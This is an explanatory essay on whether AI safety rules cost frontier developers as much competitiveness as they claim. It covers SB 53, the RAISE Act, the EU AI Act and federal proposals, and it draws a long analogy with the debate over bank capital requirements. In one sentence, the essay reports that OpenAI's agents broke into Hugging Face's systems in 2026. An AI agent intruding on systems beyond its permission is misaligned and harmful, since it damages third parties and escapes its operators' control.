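# Is the competitiveness cost of AI safety requirements as large as firms claim?

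## What firms claim, what the rules require, and how the cost is counted

AI safety requirements are legal duties on companies that develop AI, meant to reduce the chance that an AI system causes serious harm. They may require a developer to test a model before releasing it, publish its safety plans, report accidents, protect the model from theft, or wait before training or using a stronger one. Most current laws and proposals cover frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

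The usual objection to these duties is that they harm competitiveness. Opponents argue that a rule that slows one company, or one country's companies, gives an advantage to competitors that do not have to obey it, and they mostly have China in mind. They fear losing a lead, which is the time, usually given in months, that a follower would need to reach the leader's current capability. The size of the loss matters a great deal for policy. A rule that takes some of a developer's staff time may be worth having even if it lowers the risk of a disaster only slightly. If the same rule made the United States lose its lead, many people who worry about AI would oppose it too.

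### Who makes the claim

In June 2026, David Sacks, a venture investor and former White House "AI czar", said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that overregulation could erase that lead, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. His figure does not measure how many months any particular rule would take off the lead.

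The US government made a similar case abroad that September, at a G20 technology meeting in North Carolina. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, asked other countries to adopt the "Carolina Principles", whose signatories would "reserve new regulation for novel considerations". *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, reports that American officials also planned to press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. It adds that federal requirements could hurt the industry's profits if they slowed the release of new models or led companies to change how their products perform.

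Sacks measured competitiveness in months of capability, while the G20 delegation was also concerned about customers. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the progress of Chinese models had made the administration more eager to keep other countries "within the American tech ecosystem". A country can be months ahead in capability and still lose customers to a cheaper model, so evidence about one kind of competitiveness does not settle the other. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) described divisions within the administration over the policy it was urging on other countries.

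Companies and investors had made the argument earlier, against state laws. The best-known fight was over California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety protocols, be able to shut their models down, hire outside auditors and face lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's sponsor that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Meta and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it, and Andreessen Horowitz argued that it would burden start-ups and deter developers from releasing models openly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The following March, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures, and warned in the same filing that the American lead over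 China was narrow and shrinking.

Very few of these statements quantify the cost of a rule. Sacks gave the size of the lead, but Kratsios and Kwon gave only the direction of the effect, which makes their claims hard to test because almost any rule slows a firm a little. The clearest figure for an actual delay comes from Anthropic, which wants regulation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in November 2026 that the company had put off pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quoted Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That comparison is with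 other American companies, not Chinese ones. Amodei also wrote, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission, but he gave no amounts for either in that passage.

Firms take different positions on regulation. At the same G20 meeting where Elon Musk complained that European policy "inhibits progress", Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urged governments to establish safety testing for AI, TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI* reported. OpenAI moved some distance from its 2025 filing. In June 2026 it published a blueprint for a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into national law, an approach it called "reverse federalism" (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Anthropic told Newsom in 2024 that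 the amended SB 1047 probably did more good than harm.

Developers that ask for rules also have a stake in them. A large company can spread the fixed cost of an audit over more revenue than a small one can, and a legal duty binds competitors that would otherwise ignore a voluntary standard. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's advocacy had drawn accusations of regulatory capture, the charge that a firm shapes rules to suit itself. Industry support still shows that at least some frontier developers expect to be able to operate under such rules, but it provides little evidence of what the rules would cost anyone else.

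### What the law requires, and what it may require

California replaced SB 1047 with a lighter law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Every covered developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require developers to get the state's permission to train or release a model.

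As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows much the same pattern but has a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, although *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a Hoover Institution paper, lists it among laws already in effect. Illinois has since passed its own frontier safety bill.

The European Union's AI Act specifies more of what safety work must include. Since August 2025 it has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report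 serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act's timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

No US federal statute yet requires developers to test a frontier model before release. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which companies share models with federal evaluators, and it explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing. Koonin writes that President Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft and said he did not want to get in the way of American AI leadership. This is one of the few cases where the competitiveness argument visibly changed a rule. In September, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments described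 in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

Congress has several proposals before it, and most of the argument concerns pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft of June 2026, paired federal duties on frontier developers with a three-year pre-emption of state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* said these duties covered transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed the draft.

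In July the draft's two sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the bill's transparency reports, incident reports, government-licensed outside verifiers, and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The last step recorded on LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page is the bill's referral to two House committees on July 23. Senate negotiators have gone furthest. Their September draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

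Amodei's November proposals are stricter than any of the laws in force. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reproduces the main passages. Companies would assess risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. The government could use a defined administrative process to block any release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

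The proposal that bears most directly on speed is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. During the wait, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. The aim is to prevent runaway recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human understanding. As worded, the proposal restricts research but not sales, so a company could presumably still earn money from the new model during the wait. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, expects such a rule to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

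Amodei wants any federal law to mainly set a minimum standard that states may exceed, rather than pre-empt stricter state rules. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes his view that compliance with the new rules should not shield a company from liability for harm. A developer that only wanted cheap, uniform rules would probably not ask for either.

### From a rule to a lost lead

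For a safety requirement to make a country lose its lead, four things must happen in turn. The rule must raise a developer's costs. The developer must slow down as a result, instead of paying those costs out of profit or cutting something unrelated to research. Foreign rivals must slow down by less. And the difference must be large enough, compared with the existing lead, to matter.

A little arithmetic makes the third and fourth steps clearer. If the leader is *L* months ahead, a rule delays the leader by *d* months, and the follower slows by *r* months over the same period, the new lead is

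*L* − (*d* − *r*).

In a hypothetical case, the leader is eight months ahead and a rule delays it by three. The lead falls to five months if the follower does not slow at all, but only to seven if the follower slows by two, perhaps because it depends on copying the leader's work. A figure for *L* alone, which is what Sacks supplied, therefore cannot establish the size of the loss. This example covers a single delay, but a delay that recurs with each generation of models can add up.

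Koonin makes the most careful case that *r* is close to zero. Koonin argues that training leaves no physical trace like the one that lets inspectors find a uranium enrichment plant, that the methods are public, and that an authoritarian state could sign an agreement and quietly ignore it. Democracies would comply, so the burden would fall on them alone. "Regulation that slows Western development without equivalently slowing others is not a safety policy," Koonin writes. Koonin objects to rules that hold development back, but not to every duty on developers. The same paper recommends that frontier companies in the United States keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, open to a government body.

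Amodei accepts the form of this argument but disputes the quantities. The September essay argued for export controls on China along with a coordinated slowdown, which could give developers time for safety work without the United States losing its lead. In the terms above, export controls raise *r*. Lifland is less optimistic about the margin and thinks making the risk very small would take a slowdown far longer than the American lead, so the United States should seek an international agreement. Some people who think rivals may not slow down therefore do not oppose regulation.

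If Anthropic voluntarily delays a model, its domestic competitor OpenAI doesn't have to, so Anthropic alone loses ground. If a law imposed the same delay on both, their relative positions would change much less, though both might lose ground to a company abroad. This is one reason a developer might refuse to adopt a safety measure alone and still ask the government to require it.

Costs reach the developer through four channels:

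- Compliance cost is what a firm spends on staff, paperwork, audits and legal work to meet a rule. Publishing a safety framework under SB 53 is an example, and the EU's cost estimates for the AI Act mostly concern this channel.
- Computing power and performance make up a separate channel. Safety tests and monitoring use chips that could have trained or served models, and a safeguard may make a model slower or lead it to refuse harmless requests.
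- Delay is time lost before a developer can train, release or use a model. A six-week delay to one training run is not necessarily a six-week delay in capability, because other research can continue meanwhile.
- Relative position is what the firm or country loses to rivals as a result: customers, staff, investment, or months of lead. This is the competitiveness cost proper. It depends on what the rivals do as well as on the rule.

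Researchers often use the term "safety tax", or "alignment tax", for the total money, computing power, performance and time a developer gives up to make a system safer. A high safety tax need not produce a high competitiveness cost if every developer bears it. A cheap but badly timed requirement, such as a short hold on a release just before a rival's launch, may harm a firm's competitive position more than its finances.

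The laws and proposals load these channels unevenly.

| Rule or proposal | Status, December 2026 | Where the direct cost mainly falls |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Compliance |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; duties start January 2027 | Compliance |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Compliance; computing power for evaluations |
| Federal testing order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Compliance, for firms that take part |
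| FRONTIER Act | In House committees | Compliance, including outside verification |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation | Delay, if the government blocks a model |
| Amodei's waiting period | Proposal | Delay to research |

Sacks's warning fits the last two rows much better than the first three. Unless paperwork and testing turn out to be far more expensive than they look, there is no obvious way for the statutes now in force to set the United States back six months, though a power to block models might. Opponents often treat "regulation" as a single thing, and then apply an argument that has some force against a licensing regime to a reporting duty.

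### Whose cost, and compared with what

Even an accurate figure for one channel can mislead if it includes costs the firm would have incurred without the rule. The incremental cost is only what the rule adds. If a law had required exactly the six-week delay that Anthropic chose for its model, the incremental cost to Anthropic would have been close to zero, because it would have waited anyway. For a competitor with no such plan, it would have been the full six-week delay. A survey of what both firms spend on safety would not show this difference.

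The cost of a rule is hard to measure because nobody observes what a firm would have done without it. The companies that signed the White House Accord have already promised some safety practices, which should lower the incremental cost of a law requiring the same things. But they may have made those promises partly to head off such a law, and a voluntary promise can lapse when competition gets harder. If firms would otherwise have dropped the practices, the law would have a real cost later, and it would also be the reason the practices continued.

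Private cost is what a rule costs the regulated firm. If a testing requirement keeps a developer's new model off the market for a month and the developer loses $50 million in profit, that $50 million is a private cost, and the firm is right to report it.

Social cost is what the rule costs everyone together, after transfers between them cancel out. Suppose that in the same month customers switch to a competitor, which earns an extra $40 million. That money has moved from one company's shareholders to another's, so the social cost is the remaining $10 million, plus whatever customers lose by using a model that suits them less well. Any harm the testing prevents counts separately, as a benefit.

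The answer also depends on who counts as "everyone". If the competitor in the example is Chinese, the $40 million is a loss to the United States but still only a transfer for the world as a whole. Much of the political argument is about this national cost. A more serious version of the argument is that who leads affects everyone's safety. Koonin would rather have companies under democratic oversight at the frontier, and Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If they are right, losing the lead harms the world as a whole rather than only transferring money, and a full account would have to weigh that harm against the accidents and misuse that a rule prevents.

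### Why banks are a useful comparison

Banks have had the same argument with their regulators for decades over capital requirements. Bank capital, or equity, is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders and absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. A bank can lend this money out and doesn't have to set it aside. When regulators demanded more capital after the 2008 financial crisis, banks forecast serious damage to lending and growth. Economists have since been able to check those forecasts against what happened.

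A few large firms dominate both banking and AI, and they know far more about their own costs than regulators do. Firms in both industries can also do great harm to people who never dealt with them. A bank's failure can spread to other banks and leave taxpayers to cover the losses. AI has done much less damage so far, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A firm that does not expect to pay for the whole loss will tend to spend too little on preventing it, and to see a rule that makes it spend more as purely a cost.

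Bankers also warned about foreign rivals. In 2011 Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, called the new international capital rules "anti-American". The Basel accords, which began in 1988, partly addressed this problem by setting common minimum standards for banks in the main financial centers. No comparable standard binds frontier AI developers in both the United States and China.

AI policy already borrows from bank supervision. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Koonin sees merit in the idea but doubts that it carries over fully, because a bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, which gives supervisors leverage, whereas an AI company that found supervision intolerable could move abroad or release its models openly. This difference is a reason for caution about enforcement and about the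 claim that rivals would slow equally. It has less bearing on whether a cost that looks large in a firm's accounts is also large for society, a question that the bank dispute raised.

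## Why bank equity costs society less than it costs banks, and whether AI is alike

Bankers have said for decades that equity is expensive, and for their own shareholders it sometimes is. Economists who challenged them after the 2008 crisis argued that part of the claimed cost came from faulty arithmetic, and that most of the rest was a loss to banks matched by a gain to someone else. Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues (2013) set out this argument at length in *Fallacies, Irrelevant Facts, and Myths in the Discussion of Capital Regulation*, first posted in 2010. Anat Admati of Stanford and Martin Hellwig of the Max Planck Institute in Bonn made the case for general readers in *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013).

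If they are right, a bank can report its costs honestly and still give policymakers a poor idea of what a rule costs the country. The same might be true of AI developers, depending on which steps of the argument about funding also apply to engineering.

### Meeting a capital requirement without lending less

A capital requirement limits the share of its funding that a bank may borrow, while a reserve requirement makes it keep some of its assets as cash. Admati and colleagues quote Steve Bartlett of the Financial Services Roundtable, an industry lobby, who said in 2010 that "every dollar of capital is one less dollar working in the economy". That would be roughly true of a reserve requirement, but not of a capital requirement.

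Suppose a bank has funded $100 of loans with $90 of deposits and other debt and $10 of equity, and its regulator raises the minimum equity share from 10% to 20%. The bank could sell half its loans and repay $50 of debt, leaving it with $50 of loans and $10 of equity. It could sell $10 of new shares to repay debt. Or it could sell $12.50 of new shares to buy other assets, such as government bonds, and keep its loans and deposits unchanged. Only the loan sale reduces lending. A solvent bank should be able to find buyers for new shares, because its assets are worth more than it owes. If it cuts lending instead, it must find equity more expensive than debt in some way.

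### Why more equity makes each share safer

A bank that has to use more equity won't necessarily pay more for its funding overall, even though shareholders want a higher return than depositors and other creditors do. Shareholders want that return because they get paid last and so take most of the risk. In 1958 the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed that, in a market without taxes, subsidies or other frictions, a firm's mix of debt and equity only divides the risk of its assets among investors. The total risk stays the same, and so does the total return that investors want for bearing it. When more equity stands behind the same assets, each dollar of equity carries less risk, so shareholders should accept a lower return on it.

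A hypothetical bank has assets of 100, funded by 95 of debt at 4% and 5 of equity on which shareholders require 14%. Its funding costs 4.5% on average. The bank then doubles its equity to 10.

| | Equity of 5, return of 14% | Equity of 10, return still 14% | Equity of 10, return falls to 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of debt | 95 × 4% = 3.8 | 90 × 4% = 3.6 | 90 × 4% = 3.6 |
| Cost of equity | 5 × 14% = 0.7 | 10 × 14% = 1.4 | 10 × 9% = 0.9 |
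| Average funding cost | 4.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% |

The claim that equity is expensive relies on the middle column. Modigliani and Miller's result gives the one on the right. To see where the 9% comes from, start with the return that shareholders actually receive:

return on equity = return on assets + (debt ÷ equity) × (return on assets − interest rate).

If the assets earn 4.5% before interest, shareholders receive 14% when equity is 5, compared with 9% when it is 10. In a bad year, when the assets earn 3.5%, shareholders lose 6% with equity of 5 and 1% with equity of 10. In a good year, when the assets earn 5.5%, they make 34% and 19%. Doubling the equity halves these swings. The reward for risk, which was 10 points above the 4% interest rate on debt, should therefore also halve, to 5 points, bringing the shareholders' return to 9%.

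This also answers a warning from Josef Ackermann, then chief executive of Deutsche Bank, who said in 2010 that much higher capital ratios could depress banks' return on equity until nobody wanted to invest in them. The average return would fall, but in the example the return that shareholders require falls by the same amount, so they are no worse off. The answer holds only if investors notice that their shares have become safer and accept a lower return, and critics have since challenged that assumption with data.

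### Taxes and guarantees

Real banks do have reasons to prefer debt. A company can usually deduct interest from its taxable profit but cannot deduct dividends. The bank in the example has replaced 5 of debt with 5 of equity, so it no longer deducts 0.2 of interest a year. At the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%, it pays 0.042 more in tax, and its average funding cost rises from 4.5% to about 4.54%. A borrower with a $100,000 loan would pay about $42 more a year if the bank passed on the whole amount. Kashyap, Stein and Hanson (2010) estimate that a ten-point increase in capital requirements raises loan rates by 0.25 to 0.45 percentage points in the long run, which is larger than the tax effect in the example but still modest.

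The $42 is a real cost to the bank or its borrower, but the Treasury collects it and can spend it or cut another tax. Pfleiderer (2011), who co-wrote the *Fallacies* paper, gave the US Senate an analogy in which the government offers a company a tax break only if it puts its uranium-processing plant in a crowded area. A rule moving the plant to a less crowded area would cost the company its tax break, but that real loss to the company would not be a cost to the country.

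Government guarantees work similarly. Creditors who expect the state to rescue a failing bank don't charge it much for the risk of default. A bank with more equity borrows less on these terms and is less likely to need a rescue, so it loses some of the subsidy and taxpayers bear less risk. Admati and colleagues think the guarantee does more harm than the tax deduction. The deduction is worth most when a bank makes profits, while the guarantee is worth most when the bank fails, so it rewards gambling. They doubt that governments can credibly promise never to rescue a bank, or can charge banks an accurate price for the protection.

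Low equity also makes a bank's losses more likely to hurt other firms. A bank that wants to keep its equity at 3% of assets must sell more than $33 million of assets after losing $1 million. At 12.5% it must sell only $8 million, which lowers the prices of assets that other banks hold by less.

### Why shareholders fight it anyway

Banks rarely cut their debt, even when it endangers them. The loss of a subsidy may not fully explain this. In *The Leverage Ratchet Effect*, Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues explain it by looking at who gains when a company that already has debt reduces it.

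Suppose a firm owes $100 and its assets will turn out to be worth either $120 or $80, with equal odds. Ignoring interest, the debt is worth $90 today, because creditors will receive either $100 or $80. The shares are worth $10, because shareholders will receive either $20 or nothing. Now suppose the shareholders put in new money to buy back $20 of the debt. The remaining $80 would be certain to be repaid, so no creditor will sell for less than face value, and the shareholders have to pay the full $20. This raises the value of their shares from $10 to only $20, so they lose $10, which goes to the creditors.

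The result survives even when the buyback makes the firm as a whole more valuable. Suppose that a default would also destroy $10 in legal fees and disruption. Reducing the debt removes that danger, which adds $5 to the firm's total value. The shareholders still lose $10, because the creditors gain $15. When a buyback leaves the firm's total value unchanged, as in the first version of the example, shareholders lose

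(*q*′ − *q*) × *D*.

Here *D* is the debt before the buyback, and *q* and *q*′ are the prices per dollar of debt before and after it. The price rises from 0.90 to 1.00 on $100 of debt, so shareholders lose $10. With default costs added, the price starts at 0.85 and the formula gives the creditors' gain of $15. The firm's $5 gain covers part of that, and the shareholders pay the other $10. A larger saving from avoiding default would go to the creditors, so it would not help shareholders. The same incentives lead shareholders to borrow more when times are good, which is why Admati and colleagues speak of a ratchet.

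Creditors who expect this will charge more for their loans from the start, so shareholders might be better off if they could promise never to borrow too much. But they can't make that promise binding. Admati and Hellwig argue in *Bank Leverage, Welfare, and Regulation* that a capital rule makes it binding, and would therefore be useful even if bank failures harmed nobody else.

Because of the ratchet, how hard a bank fights a rule is weak evidence of the rule's cost to society. Shareholders will fight a rule that raises total wealth if the gains go to creditors and taxpayers. The fight over capital rules continues in the United States, where regulators proposed loosening them in March 2026. In their objection to the Federal Reserve, Admati, Pfleiderer and Seru (2026) attached an earlier letter in which they pointed out that banks pay out equity to shareholders while saying that equity requirements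 stop them from lending. The payouts show that the banks had the money, but not whether the missing loans would have been profitable with more equity behind them. The banks would have to settle that question to make their case.

### How well the argument stands up

*The Bankers' New Clothes* says that raising equity from 3% to 25% of banks' assets would have "no cost to society whatsoever". DeAngelo and Stulz (2013) dispute that claim in *Liquid-claim production, risk management, and bank capital structure*. They argue that bank debt is itself a useful product. People accept a lower interest rate on deposits because the money is safe and they can withdraw it at any time. A bank that replaces deposits with shares therefore produces less of something customers value, which is a loss to society as well as to the bank.

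Banks in DeAngelo and Stulz's model choose to borrow heavily even though the model leaves out taxes, bailouts and misbehaving managers. High borrowing alone therefore does not prove that something has distorted a bank's choices. The banks in the model can also hedge away all their risk, so there are no crises for a capital rule to prevent, and DeAngelo and Stulz say the model is a starting point, not a policy recommendation. Stulz disclosed that he sat on the board of a bank affected by capital requirements.

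A bank can still keep all its deposits if it sells new shares and buys securities with the money, as in the $12.50 example. But DeAngelo and Stulz calculated that banks would need 29% more assets to bring debt down from 90% to 70% of assets this way. For US commercial banks in 2013, that meant about $4 trillion, more than a fifth of the value of all US listed shares. Banks that were already too big to fail would get bigger, somebody would have to manage the new assets, and banks might end up with large voting stakes in ordinary companies.

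Admati and colleagues answer that the economy would contain the same assets as before. Investors would own some of them through bank shares instead of mutual funds, and the government could split up banks that grew too large. They add that almost $4 trillion of US commercial banks' funding in March 2010, about a third of the total, was neither deposits nor equity, so banks could replace some of it with equity without reducing deposits. Hellwig (2015), in *Liquidity Provision and Equity Funding of Banks*, argues that liquidity is itself a reason for more equity. When banks can fail, equity helps to keep deposits liquid, because a deposit in a failing bank is no longer easy to withdraw.

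DeAngelo and Stulz have the stronger argument on the narrow point, because nobody has shown that moving trillions of dollars of assets onto banks' books would be free. But they accept that there is "a solid case" for regulating the capital of real banks. They want regulators to weigh a social cost above zero against the benefit of fewer crises, which is a weaker claim than the bankers' claim that equity requirements stifle growth.

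Baker and Wurgler (2014), in *Do Strict Capital Requirements Raise the Cost of Capital?*, challenged the assumption that investors accept lower returns on safer shares. They followed nearly 4,000 US banks over 40 years. As theory predicts, banks with more capital had much safer shares. Beta, which measures how strongly a share moves with the whole stock market, was 0.93 for the least capitalized group and 0.50 for the most capitalized. But a portfolio of low-beta banks returned 0.16 percentage points a month more than a portfolio of high-beta ones. Economists have found the same anomaly in other industries, and some attribute it to investors overpaying for risky shares, as they might for lottery tickets.

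This is evidence for the middle column of the bank example, in which the risk falls but the price of equity does not. Baker and Wurgler calculated that ten more percentage points of capital would raise a typical bank's funding cost from 0.4 points above the risk-free rate to between 1.0 and 1.3 points above it. In the 2015 *American Economic Review* version, they wrote more cautiously that the premium "could double".

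Admati and colleagues reply that past returns are a noisy guide to what investors require, and that estimating an average return to within a few percentage points can take centuries of data. They also cite a study that adjusted for risk differently and found that heavily indebted banks do have to offer investors higher returns. Even if Baker and Wurgler are right, some of the extra cost is a transfer, because a bank that sells overpriced risky shares gets cheap funding at its investors' expense. But if higher loan rates put off sound borrowers, that would be a real loss to society. Baker and Wurgler allow that much higher capital requirements may be worth having once all the costs and benefits are counted.

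Two other objections look weaker. Some economists hold that debt disciplines bank managers, because creditors who can withdraw at short notice will watch how their money is used. Admati and Hellwig (2013) call this "an academic myth" in *Does Debt Discipline Bankers?*. Insured depositors have little reason to watch anyone. Short-term lenders kept renewing their loans in the years before 2008 while banks accumulated bad mortgages, then stopped all at once. US companies outside finance have historically funded more than half of their assets with equity, with no sign that their managers behave worse.

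The remaining objection is that investors may pay less for new shares. Managers know more about a bank than outsiders do, so investors may take a share sale as a hint that the shares are overpriced. This is a real problem for a single bank that chooses to sell. It mostly disappears if the bank builds up equity by keeping its profits, or if the regulator makes every bank sell shares on a fixed schedule, since a required sale doesn't reveal what managers think of the price. Kashyap and colleagues also expect raising new equity to cost banks more than holding it, and conclude that regulators should phase in higher requirements.

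The claim that bank equity has no social cost is too strong, but equity does cost society less than it costs banks. Taxes and government guarantees would create this gap even if the rest of Modigliani and Miller's argument were wrong.

### Safety work uses up engineers, chips and time

The whole bank argument would apply to a law that made AI developers replace borrowing with new shares, but the safety requirements in force and under discussion take up engineers' time and computing power instead. An engineer who spends a month testing a model for dangerous abilities can't spend that month building a product, and a chip that runs the tests can't train the next model at the same time. Society loses what they would have produced, just as the developer does. Nothing offsets the developer's cost the way the fall from 14% to 9% offset the bank's.

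The bank conclusion doesn't carry over to AI, mainly because more equity changes who bears a loss, while safety work consumes resources. If a round of tests costs $20 million in wages and computing power, its social cost starts at about $20 million. A few compliance expenses may still be transfers, such as an auditor's profit margin or a fine paid to the state.

Another difference favors safety rules, because a test that finds a dangerous flaw in a model can prevent the accident altogether. Swapping debt for equity does not by itself make any loan less likely to go bad, and Modigliani and Miller assume that the total risk of a firm's assets stays fixed. Admati and colleagues do, however, expect bankers with more of their own money at stake to lend more carefully. A safety requirement may therefore cost society more than a capital requirement and also achieve more. Supporters of AI safety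 rules have to estimate both the cost and the benefit, whereas supporters of bank capital could argue their case almost without measuring the benefit because they put the social cost so close to zero.

The social cost of an AI rule can even exceed the private cost. The developer in the earlier example loses $50 million of profit when a rule holds back its model for a month. If customers would have gained $200 million from the model beyond what they paid for it, and no substitute is available, society loses $250 million before counting any safety benefit. DeAngelo and Stulz's point about deposits thus carries over to AI much better than Modigliani and Miller's result does. Customers lose much less from the delay when other companies sell models of similar quality.

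The tax step has no obvious counterpart in AI either. A developer can generally deduct a safety engineer's salary like any other, so the tax system doesn't subsidize skimping on safety the way it subsidizes bank debt.

Banks and AI developers also differ in where business goes when rules tighten. DeAngelo and Stulz warn that limits on regulated banks push activity toward "shadow banks", firms that do similar work outside the rules. Admati and colleagues reply that before 2008 most of the heavily indebted shadow banks were vehicles that regulated banks had set up and guaranteed, so supervisors could have stopped the shift by enforcing existing rules. A US regulator can't stop a shift to a Chinese AI developer that way. The bank theory therefore can't be used to determine how much ground a regulated company would lose in a race with a foreign one.

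### When a developer doesn't pay for the harm it risks

Like banks, AI developers may pay for only part of the harm they risk causing, and so have too little reason to prevent it.

A simple calculation shows how this separates private from social cost. Let a safety measure cost *C* and reduce the probability of an accident by *p*. The accident would do harm *H*, and the developer expects to pay a share *s* of it. The measure then costs

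- the developer *C* − *s* × *p* × *H*, and
- society *C* − *p* × *H*.

Suppose a safety measure costs a developer $20 million and makes a $10 billion accident less likely by half a percentage point, preventing $50 million of expected harm. Society gains a net $30 million. But if the developer would pay for only a fifth of the damage, the measure saves it an expected $10 million, so it loses $10 million overall and has good reason to object. If it had to pay for at least 40% of the damage, it would adopt the measure without any law.

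But if the same measure cost $80 million, the developer would lose $70 million and society would lose $30 million as well. The gap between private and social cost is a reason to distrust a developer's view of whether a rule is worth having, but it doesn't make every rule worthwhile or mean that the developer has exaggerated its own costs.

The leverage ratchet has a loose parallel in AI. Bank shareholders resist cutting debt because creditors get the benefit, and a developer's shareholders may resist safety work because the public does. The public is in a weaker position than a bank's creditors. A lender that fears a bank will take on too much risk can charge a higher interest rate or demand conditions, at least if it doesn't expect the bank to be rescued. Someone whose hospital shuts down because of an AI-assisted cyberattack had no contract with the developer and no chance to charge it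 for the risk.

Some shareholders may lose less from safety rules than their company does. Admati and colleagues note that people who own bank shares usually also own shares in other companies, pay taxes and hold deposits, so a financial crisis hurts them in those ways too. Similarly, a major AI accident could damage the other holdings of anyone who owns shares in an AI developer through a broad index fund. Founders and employees with most of their wealth in one company have much more to lose from a rule that slows it down.

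### What liability, insurance and reputation cover

The gap would close if developers expected to pay for all the harm they caused. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, starts from the textbook result that a company takes the right amount of care when it is rational and well informed and the courts make it pay in full. Trout then lists the reasons this can fail. The best-known is that a company can owe more than it owns, which lawyers call being judgment-proof.

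If a developer worth $50 billion causes $300 billion of damage, its victims can recover at most a sixth of their losses. A safeguard that would limit the damage to $100 billion is worth nothing to the developer's shareholders, because they lose everything either way. The incident Amodei fears, which does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, would exceed what many companies could pay, though Google could cover much more of it than a start-up could. Unlike American bank shareholders, who once had double, triple or even unlimited liability, shareholders of AI companies can't lose more than they invested. Liability should work much better for smaller accidents that a developer could pay for, provided that victims can show in court where the harm came from.

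The fines in California's SB 53 add little incentive to prevent large accidents. The maximum of $1 million per violation may be enough to make a developer file its reports on time, but it is tiny compared with the harm the law is meant to prevent.

Insurance could help if insurers acted as private inspectors. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has reason to check a developer's safety practices, charge careless companies more and refuse to cover the worst. But insurance also gives a company less reason to be careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. Trout finds that insurers have reduced harm on balance in some industries and failed in others, where they underpriced risks to win customers or made only superficial safety checks. Insurance looks most promising for catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, since market pressure is weakest there, but policies typically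 exclude those risks.

Trout therefore doesn't expect the market to produce the right kind of insurance by itself. He proposes a narrow legal mandate to insure against catastrophic risks, which would encourage a few major developers to form a specialized insurer, ideally one they own together. Each would be barred from insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

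An insurance mandate is the AI rule closest to a capital requirement. If the premium matches the harm a developer is expected to cause, most of it is a cost that victims would otherwise have borne. The new cost to society would be only the insurer's overheads, such as staff and inspections, plus any safety work the developer did to lower its premium. But the developer's accounts would show a large new expense, so it would be easy to repeat the bankers' mistake of treating a private cost as a cost to society.

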